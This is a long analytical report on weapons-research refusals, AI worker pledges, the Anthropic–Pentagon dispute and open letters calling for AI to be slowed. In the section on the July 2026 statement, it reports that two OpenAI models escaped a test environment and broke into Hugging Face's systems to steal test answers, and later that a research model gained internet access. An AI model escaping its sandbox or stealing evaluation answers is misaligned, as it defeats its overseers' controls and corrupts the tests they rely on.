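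### Seven thousand refusals of Star Wars money

The largest refusal came in the United States, over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". President Reagan announced this plan to defend the country against nuclear missiles, partly from space, in 1983. Its budget was $1.4 billion in fiscal 1985 and $2.8 billion in 1986. Physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell began circulating petitions in 1985. In the text reproduced by the American Physical Society, signers pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to do the same.

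In many departments, a large share of the faculty signed. By the end of September, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed, according to Physics Today. At Princeton, 42 of 56 physics faculty and senior researchers signed, as did 25 of 42 mathematics faculty. By May 1986 the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, with majorities in 59 physics departments. Nadis reports that more than 7,000 Americans had signed by 1988, including 57% of the faculty in the country's 20 highest-rated physics departments.

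Signing carried some risk. In 1985 the director of an army engineering laboratory at the University of Illinois ordered an end to collaboration with scientists who publicly opposed SDI, but withdrew the order after heavy criticism. The following year Donald Hicks, the defense official in charge of research contracts, said he was free to withhold money from scientists who spoke out against Pentagon policy. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, cites a report that many of SDI's opponents ordinarily accepted other military funding, so such threats could have worried them.

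Other signers presumably had no use for SDI money anyway. Nobody seems to have matched signers' names with later contracts, so we don't know how many kept the pledge or how many gave up a grant they would otherwise have had.

### When refusers can be replaced

Even perfect follow-through wouldn't necessarily have left SDI short of researchers. Suppose a programme has J jobs, and Q qualified people would take them if nobody refused. If a share r refuses, the number of empty jobs is

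J − (1 − r)Q, or zero if that is negative.

| Invented case | Qualified people | Share refusing | Still willing | Jobs | Empty jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common skill | 1,000 | 60% | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Common skill, near-total refusal | 1,000 | 95% | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Rare skill | 120 | 60% | 48 | 100 | 52 |

In the first row, every job still gets filled when six hundred people refuse. Jobs there go unfilled only if more than 90% refuse, whereas for the rare skill the threshold is about 17%. The same arithmetic applies to engineers who refuse military AI work.

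Refusal can still lower the quality of recruits even when every job is filled. If the first programme wanted the best 100 people and the refusers were spread evenly across ability levels, it would have to recruit down to roughly the 250th best. James Ionson, who ran the SDI office that funded university research, answered that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one", according to Nadis.

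SDI mostly resembled the first row. The programme depended little on universities. In *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that businesses had 83.4% of the $959 million in fiscal 1985 contracts it could sort by type of contractor, while educational institutions had 1.9%. These figures cover only main contracts, so they miss university researchers who worked for a contractor. They also mostly predate the pledge, so they show how little the programme needed from universities to begin with.

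Many academics were also willing to work on SDI. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* describes a poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists, in which 62% opposed deploying SDI but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it. At Cornell, where the pledge had begun, the head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty were interested in SDI contracts. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that one Cornell engineer used SDI money for pioneering work on semiconductor crystals. Bridger concludes that thousands of scientists and engineers took the contracts that others refused.

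The people SDI needed most worked in government and industrial laboratories, and few of them could sign the pledge. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, explained that for them, promising not to work on SDI would have amounted to promising to resign. He and others instead organised an open letter asking Congress to limit the programme, and more than 2,000 current and former laboratory staff signed it. Most of the pledge's signatories were therefore professors, whose work the programme needed least.

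Universities can also replace each other in military research. During the Vietnam War, student protests made such research unwelcome on some leading campuses. Bridger describes how Asa Knowles, the president of Northeastern University in Boston, presented his university to defence companies as a more sympathetic alternative. In 1970 he told them they could avoid "extremist attitudes" by hiring his students, and Northeastern's research contracts grew greatly over the following decade.

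### Refusing to lend a name

Officials wanted famous physicists for their reputations as well as their labour. In March 1985 Ionson told university researchers that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" to SDI and encourage Congress to fund it more generously, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. A programme can replace a competent engineer more easily than a Nobel laureate whose name makes it look respectable. The pledge's signatories argued that researchers who took part would lend their institution's name to a dubious programme.

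The SDI boycott may have worked mainly as publicity. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'*, John Kogut, one of the Illinois organisers, said that slowing SDI's growth would give Congress time to reassess it. Officials contradicted each other about the boycott's effect. A spokesman said in October 1987 that it had had "absolutely no impact", but a year earlier General James Abrahamson, the programme's director, had admitted that the opponents' campaign to sign people up was "having a lot of impact" and that he would have liked many of them on his side.

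Congress cut the programme's fiscal 1987 request from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, Scribner reports in *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, although that was still more than SDI had received the year before. Members were also turning against the plan for several other reasons, including experts' published doubts about the technology and a dispute over a missile treaty with the Soviet Union. A congressional aide who worked on SDI told Nadis that he couldn't say how much of the change was due to the boycott, "but it all adds up".

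## Pledges against autonomous weapons and military AI

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, announced a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge was similar to the promise American physicists made when they began refusing Star Wars money in 1985. By the time of the announcement, 2,400 people and more than 160 organisations had signed, including the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk, according to *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). By August 2026 the pledge had 5,218 signatures.

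Some of the pledge's signers had earlier signed letters asking the United Nations to consider regulating autonomous weapons. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) notes that the pledge was their first promise about their own work.

### What the promise covers

Conn defines lethal autonomous weapons as ones that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. This excludes drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons, such as a ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles.

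The pledge therefore doesn't cover a lot of military AI. Suppose software searches drone footage and proposes fifty people to attack, and an officer approves each one after looking at the screen for ten seconds. The engineer who wrote the software hasn't broken the pledge, because a person made every final decision and the signers didn't specify how much thought a human decision requires.

The word "support" is even vaguer. Somebody who writes the targeting code for an autonomous weapon clearly supports its development. It is less clear whether an engineer does so by improving a general-purpose chatbot, knowing that her employer sells it to an army that might build it into a weapon. If "support" is read broadly, a signer at almost any leading AI company would be in breach by now, but almost nobody would be if it is read narrowly.

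### The signers' record

No published study appears to have followed up the people who signed, so the share who kept their pledges is unknown. The table covers a few of the best-known signers.

| Signer | Relevant conduct by late 2026 | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, AI researchers | No reported work on such weapons | Apparently kept |
| Clearpath Robotics, robot maker | Promised again in 2022 not to arm its robots | Apparently kept |
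| Elon Musk | His companies entered a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms | Impossible to tell, but the closest to a breach |
| Google DeepMind and Demis Hassabis | Google supplies its AI models for classified military work | Impossible to tell |

The first two rows are weak evidence that signing changed anything. Russell had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, and Conn describes Clearpath's founder, Ryan Gariepy, as a long-standing opponent of them, so neither was likely to start building them in 2019.

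Musk's case is harder to judge. In February 2026, Manson reported in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that Musk's company SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI were competing for a $100 million Pentagon prize to develop drone swarms that obey spoken commands. The contest's five phases began with software and moved on to tests with real drones. The later phases called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and, ultimately, "launch to termination".

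Tangermann, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, compares this bid with the wording of the pledge and concludes that Musk now wants to develop the killer drones he used to oppose. The bid is a change of direction, but it breaks his promise only if the drones choose their own targets. They would do so if a commander told them to clear a valley and left them to work out whom to attack, but not if she told them to attack a particular truck. The public descriptions of the contest fit either kind of swarm.

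A company could take part in the same contest in a role further removed from autonomous weapons. OpenAI supported another firm's bid, but according to the submission, its technology would only turn commanders' instructions into digital ones and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have any authority over targeting.

### Project Maven and Google's principles

Google, DeepMind's parent company, made a separate promise in 2018, when it was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help identify targets. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project, and several resigned. Google let the contract expire, and Palantir took over the work.

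The protest also led Google to publish a set of AI principles. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company would not design or deploy AI for weapons intended to hurt people, or for surveillance that violates international norms. This rule was much broader than DeepMind's pledge on autonomous weapons. A guidance system for a missile that a soldier aims and fires would have broken Google's rule but not the pledge.

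In February 2025 Google removed its rule against using AI for weapons or surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that Hassabis wrote the blog post about the new principles with James Manyika, a senior vice president. They argued that there was a global competition for leadership in the field, that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

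Dropping the ban on all weapons did not in itself break Hassabis's 2018 promise, because a company can drop such a ban without building an autonomous weapon. But he did give up a wide safety margin, since the ban had also covered weapons outside the pledge.

DeepMind's engineers would breach the pledge if they trained a model to choose human targets for a drone that fires without anyone's approval, or if, at the Pentagon's request, they removed a safety filter that was stopping their model from running such a weapon. Knowingly selling a model for that purpose would also be a breach, since the signers promised not to support the weapons' development or use.

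### Six robot makers

Clearpath made its second promise in October 2022, together with Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. The six companies said they would not arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so, and would review customers' plans where possible. This promise went further than the 2018 pledge in one respect, by covering weapons that a person aims and fires.

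Boston Dynamics already banned its customers from using its robot dog, Spot, as a weapon, so signing the pledge probably changed little there. Unitree, a Chinese company that sells some robot dogs for only a few thousand dollars, is a harder case. In 2023 US Marines tested a rocket launcher mounted on a robot dog that journalists identified as a Unitree model. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog carrying a rifle at a military exercise in Cambodia. Observers again identified the maker as Unitree, which said it did not sell to the Chinese military.

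If that is true, Unitree may have kept its promise while armies armed its robots. A company that sells cheap robots to the public can't easily find out what a buyer will bolt onto them, or who will own them a year later. It could refuse updates and spare parts to buyers it catches arming them, but that would do little to stop an army that can buy another robot through a middleman.

### The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic

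The largest recent test of AI workers' promises and petitions began with a dispute over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed the $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

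In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeal court's account, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

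The company's dispute with the Pentagon was over two specific uses and who had the authority to rule them out. It was not refusing to help build weapons in general. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026), it submitted its own proposal to the drone swarm contest during the negotiations.

As the deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI, which were also negotiating with the Pentagon, began signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". The signatories asked their leaders to keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. They argued that the Pentagon could play the companies off against each other only while none of them knew the others' positions (quoted in Reece, 2026).

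On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on the employees' open letter. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the total soon passed 450, with almost 400 from Google, and about half of the signers gave their names. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 900 people had signed by 10 March.

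OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It had publicly supported Anthropic's limits and said its contract protected them, although some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Chief executive Sam Altman later apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

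Meanwhile, the Pentagon carried out its threat. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later his chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Anthropic sued, and employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting the company.

### Google's two decisions

Google withdrew from a Pentagon drone swarm contest on 11 February 2026, although its proposal had advanced. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review, but that the company officially attributed it to "resourcing".

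In late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". A day earlier, more than 580 employees, including more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, had urged Pichai to refuse such work, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. A third of the signers stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation.

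The contract includes a statement that the Pentagon should not use Gemini for mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. But experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this statement does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use.

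It is impossible to tell whether DeepMind has kept its 2018 pledge, because Google can't see what the military asks Gemini to do on a classified network. If an autonomous weapon were using Gemini, neither DeepMind nor the public would necessarily find out. DeepMind's defenders could say that nobody supports a use they don't know about, though critics could reply that its leaders knew they would be unable to check. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run inside a drone, so the most obvious kind of breach is unlikely for now.

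### What the letter changed

"We Will Not Be Divided" failed in its main aim, because both companies signed. OpenAI's leaders had barely had time to respond when the company made its announcement, on a day when the letter had only a few hundred names, while Google's leaders had two months.

The letter may have influenced the terms of the deals, but the evidence for that is thin. Altman promised to renegotiate after his own staff, his customers and a good part of the public had objected, and nobody can isolate the contribution of one letter. The comparison with Google is also discouraging. About eight times as many signers worked at Google as at OpenAI when the letter had 450 names, yet legal experts judged Google's contract to be the more permissive. (OpenAI is far smaller, so its 50 or so signers were probably a larger share of its staff.)

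Google's circumstances had changed since its employees won in 2018. Maven was worth a few million dollars, and abandoning it cost the company little. By 2026 Google could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, and it had seen what happened to the one company that refused. A former employee who had resigned over Maven also told Nolan that layoffs had reduced workers' leverage, and that after 2018 Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff once used to organise.

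The signatories also made no threats. When OpenAI's staff forced their board to bring back Altman in 2023, about nine-tenths of them had signed a letter saying they might leave. Google's parent company employs more than 180,000 people, so even if all 900 signatories had worked there, they would have made up about half a percent of its staff.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, expected Google to tolerate losing a hundred ordinary engineers, but not ten people it could hardly replace (*Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner, 2026). He therefore focused on Jeff Dean rather than on numbers. Dean, Google's chief scientist, co-leads the Gemini project and had signed the 2018 pledge. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking him to stop any deal that crossed the same lines.

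Dean publicly joined the court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner doesn't believe that Dean used his leverage to stop Google's deal, and complains that he "remains at Google despite his pledge". But Dean had promised not to support autonomous weapons, which is different from promising to resign if his employer sold AI to the military. Whether he has broken his promise is uncertain for the same reason that DeepMind's record is.

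Turner also criticises Russell and Bengio. By his account, Bengio's office declined to make a statement about the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic. Russell agreed at a conference to seek a statement from the organisation he led and promised a poll of its members, but neither the statement nor the poll appeared. This account comes from one participant, and some of the events were private. His complaint that these campaigners missed a chance to speak out is fair, but it doesn't show that either man broke the pledge, because signers never promised to speak out.

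Turner himself and a Google director both left after Google signed. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported the director's departure in June. In October the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Resigning is a much stronger signal of commitment than signing a letter because it means giving up a job, but only a handful of people have done it.

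Some staff have since sought a form of pressure with legal force. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two unions asked a British government body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot on representing about 1,000 DeepMind employees. Unlike a petition, the result would bind Google. But the law would only require the company to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, so staff would still have to persuade it to discuss its military customers.

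### A penalty for refusing

Anthropic's case shows that a promise can become more expensive to keep after a company has made it. In the model of keeping and breaking pledges, T is what a signer would gain by giving in. For Anthropic, T was at first the value of a contract. Once Hegseth threatened the designation, T also included the losses Anthropic could avoid by giving in, such as lost business with defence contractors that the designation would bar from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

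Courts have disagreed about whether the government may do this. The Pentagon relied on two designations under different laws, which Anthropic challenged separately. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had ample grounds for treating Claude's continued presence in its systems as a security risk.

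On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to hear the case again. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. If the designation survives, any AI company that supplies the US military will have to consider that it could lose more than the contract in question by keeping a limit on its products.

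### Treaty talks

Governments have not adopted the laws that the 2018 pledge called for. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that has restricted weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

Countries met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide, among other things, whether to start negotiating binding rules. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and the US proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Countries that wanted binding rules, including Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

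On the last morning, the negotiators announced a compromise. A group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only then will the member countries decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate.

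Support for binding rules has nevertheless grown. Conn reported in 2018 that 26 countries backed some kind of ban. By November 2026, campaigners counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The second figure uses a looser test, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The pledge accounts for at most a small part of the growth, because the Red Cross, the UN secretary-general and a large coalition of campaign groups have also been pressing for binding rules.

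### Did the pledges hold?

An optimist could argue that without the pledge and the protests, the issue might have disappeared. The Pentagon's AI suppliers could have signed its terms without mentioning autonomous weapons, but OpenAI and Google both felt the need to address them. Google gave up its place in a $100 million contest after an ethics review. Dean had already taken a public position, so Turner could approach him on that basis. On this view, the pledge and the protests made it more awkward and expensive for a company to do this work, even though they couldn't forbid it.

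On a pessimistic reading, these promises lasted only until someone powerful wanted them broken. Google dropped its ban on weapons work after less than seven years, when competitors and a new government made it inconvenient. OpenAI endorsed Anthropic's limits and signed its own deal within days. Musk promised not to support autonomous weapons and later bid on a swarm project.

Broad pledges against weapons work have not held. A company that once refused all such work now supplies its best models to classified networks, despite letters of protest from its employees. The narrower 2018 pledge has done better, in that no well-known signer has clearly built a weapon that selects human targets on its own. The pledge deserves little credit for this, however, because the leading AI companies could win military contracts without working on anything close to such a weapon, so their staff have had little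 to gain by breaking it.

Google's withdrawal from the drone swarm contest is the best candidate for a real effect from the pledge, since the company gave up something it had a good chance of winning. The records of its ethics review could show whether the reviewers were thinking of the pledge, the old principles, or just the bad publicity that would follow. Signers can expect stronger temptations soon, because the Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, one of the two organisations behind the contest.

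## Open letters asking for AI to be slowed or regulated

Unlike the 2018 weapons pledge, the best-known letters about AI in general contain only an appeal, not a promise by their signers. It is therefore fairer to judge them by whether they got attention, whether anyone with the power to act did what the signers wanted, and whether the signers' own conduct fits what they asked of others.

| Text | Who signed | What they asked for | Of whom | What followed |
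| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Over 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI labs, then governments if the labs refused | Wide publicity, but no leading lab announced a pause |
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Nobody in particular | Politicians quoted it, and Britain held a summit on AI safety |
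| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Freedom to criticise their employers over risks, and protection from retaliation | AI companies | California passed a narrower whistleblower law in 2025 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Over 100,000 people, including Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Nobody named, but only governments could do it | No country with a leading lab has banned it |
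| "Pacing the Frontier" statement, July 2026 | Over 1,100 staff of leading labs | Support for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI | The US government | A voluntary accord and a hotline with China, but no law |

Most of the events in the last column had several causes, and some had started before anyone signed.

### A pause that nobody took

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every leading developer.

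No leading lab announced a pause. Altman said that April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He didn't present this as a response to the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail, so OpenAI may have done part of what the signers wanted without changing its plans. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4.

For *Why They're Worried*, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, contacted the first hundred signers of the letter asking for a six-month pause and interviewed those who were willing to talk. Many of them hadn't expected the pause to happen, or to achieve much if it did. Relatively few were mainly worried about human extinction. More objected to the speed at which companies such as Google and OpenAI were competing, and feared disinformation, biased advice, or more power for already powerful firms. Several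 hoped to alert the public and push regulators to act.

These were early signers who agreed to an interview, so they may not represent the other 30,000. But their answers affect how to judge the letter's success, because a signer who only wanted attention got it within days. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act wrote that they disagreed with some of the letter's more alarmist claims but shared its core message, and called for an international summit. They were already drafting a law, so the letter probably affected their urgency more than their decision to write one.

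Musk's signature attracted the most suspicion. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced it publicly in July, well within the proposed six-month pause. This broke no promise, because the signers had asked for a pause by everyone, and a person can sincerely want that while refusing to stop alone and lose ground to competitors. The pause would also have let Musk train xAI's first model, released that November, since it was weaker than GPT-4 by the company's own figures.

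Musk's signature is weak evidence of his motives. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while a newcomer caught up. Musk would have had a reason to sign whether he was frightened of AI or merely wanted to slow a rival, so his signature fails Spence's test for an informative signal.

The extinction-risk statement, a single sentence, came out two months later. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address that September. Britain announced its AI safety summit about a week after the statement appeared, but the prime minister had already discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before the statement. The timing suggests that the statement strengthened an existing effort.

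### The right to warn

The thirteen signers of the 2024 letter, six of them anonymous, made much more specific requests. They asked AI companies to do four things: drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, support open criticism, and not punish staff who go public after other channels fail. They argued that staff are among the few people who can hold these companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements stop them from doing so.

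The biggest change in non-disclosure terms happened before the letter. In mid-May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised the next day. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their shares, and released most of them from the promise. The letter appeared on 4 June. An Anthropic co-founder later wrote that Anthropic had been removing similar terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, so the letter could not have caused that change either.

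Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, deserves credit for the change at OpenAI because his refusal to sign the company's exit agreement helped bring its terms to light. When he left in 2024, he expected that refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth, and few people would do that just to look principled.

The letter more plausibly influenced the law. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, bars large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or their superiors, and requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions resemble two of the letter's four requests, but the law protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing such risks, and it doesn't cover disclosures to the press. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025, but Congress hadn't passed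 it when California's law took effect in January 2026.

An earlier California bill with whistleblower protections was already before the legislature when the letter came out, so the idea didn't come from the letter. But some signers kept working on the issue. William Saunders testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, and he and Kokotajlo publicly supported the bill, which the governor vetoed. The signers' later lobbying probably did more than the letter, but the letter had made them people legislators would want to hear from.

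### Asking for brakes

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 had by far the most signatures of the five and made the largest demand, but none of the leading labs' chief executives signed it. By contrast, everyone who signed the July 2026 statement worked in the industry, but it asked for very little.

In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement at its launch on 28 July. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The website of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) later listed 1,171 names.

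The signers worried that if AI automates AI research, each generation of models could help build the next faster than people can understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing the work.

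They didn't specify the tools, but the labs would need some. If five companies agreed not to use a new model for AI research until two months after they finished training it, each would have to know when the others had finished and which models their researchers were using in the meantime. Today, each company would have to take its rivals' word for this.

The signers made no promises themselves and did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) that "they don't want a pause", only the option of pausing with outside support.

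Events may have persuaded more people to sign than the letter's text did. That month OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The government had also begun to slow some releases without a letter asking it to. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another model. But the signers feared that labs would use unreleased models for their own research, which a rule about releases doesn't prevent.

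### The September call and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement by arguing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He proposed that each lab host outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting outside evaluators.

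Amodei was unconvinced by the 2023 pause letter and did not sign it. He wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. In 2026, he argued that an extra year or two would let researchers learn a great deal from the models they already had. He had changed his mind about timing, which didn't contradict anything he had signed, including the extinction-risk statement.

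He attributed the change to drastically faster AI progress since about the summer and to the Hugging Face break-in, which he said could have been catastrophic with more capable models. He took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the July statement and linked to it, but didn't list the statement among his reasons.

Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that this came a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's resignation may have influenced the chief executives' decision to speak as much as a thousand signatures did, but nobody can separate the two effects.

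President Trump dismissed the idea the next day. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". Amodei had also asked for a waiver from antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, told the labs to go ahead and slow down without one.

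Sacks was right that a company needs nobody's permission to slow down by itself. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman took a similar view, saying OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. But Sacks's answer doesn't help if, as the July signers thought, each company is afraid to slow down alone. An agreement to slow down together might be illegal.

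On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as deliberately light. It calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and refers only vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is closer to the international effort the July signers wanted, but a hotline helps governments react to accidents without slowing the work that might cause them.

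### Did anyone slow down?

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company began the second pause to deal with a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. This was not the slowdown that Altman and Amodei had called for, although it began eight days after Altman agreed with Amodei. Any responsible lab would presumably have done the same if no one had signed anything, so the letters may at most have made stopping less embarrassing.

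Anthropic's delay is a better candidate for a real effect. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no security incident prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on stronger models to projects such as alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

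Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic changed its schedule without an accident forcing it to, but it is unclear how much the September call contributed. Amodei runs the company and wrote the call himself, so he may have already been planning a delay and written the essay to explain it. Still, having taken a public position, he would have looked foolish by December if Anthropic had carried on at full speed. Outsiders also have only the company's word that training was due to begin in November. Large projects often slip, and a company could describe an ordinary delay as restraint.

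Measurements of AI's abilities don't show a slowdown. On 20 November the evaluator METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR tracks a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon of the best public models rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026, and METR found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

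This can't tell us whether the September call failed, because companies had done much of the work on November's models before Amodei published his essay. But the doubling time does give a sense of scale. If the horizon doubles every 110 days, then over a delay of d days it grows by a factor of

2^(d/110).

| Delay | Length | Growth in the time horizon over that period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's autumn pause | 11 days | ×1.07 |
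| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for capabilities research | 14 days | ×1.09 |
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining | 6 weeks | ×1.30 |
| The wait that Amodei wants in law | 60 to 90 days | ×1.46 to ×1.76 |
| The pause requested in 2023 | 6 months | ×3.17 |

These figures are closer to upper limits on how much progress each delay holds back, because they assume that all progress stops in the meantime. Anthropic's researchers can keep using their previous model during the 14 days, and its rivals have not promised to wait.

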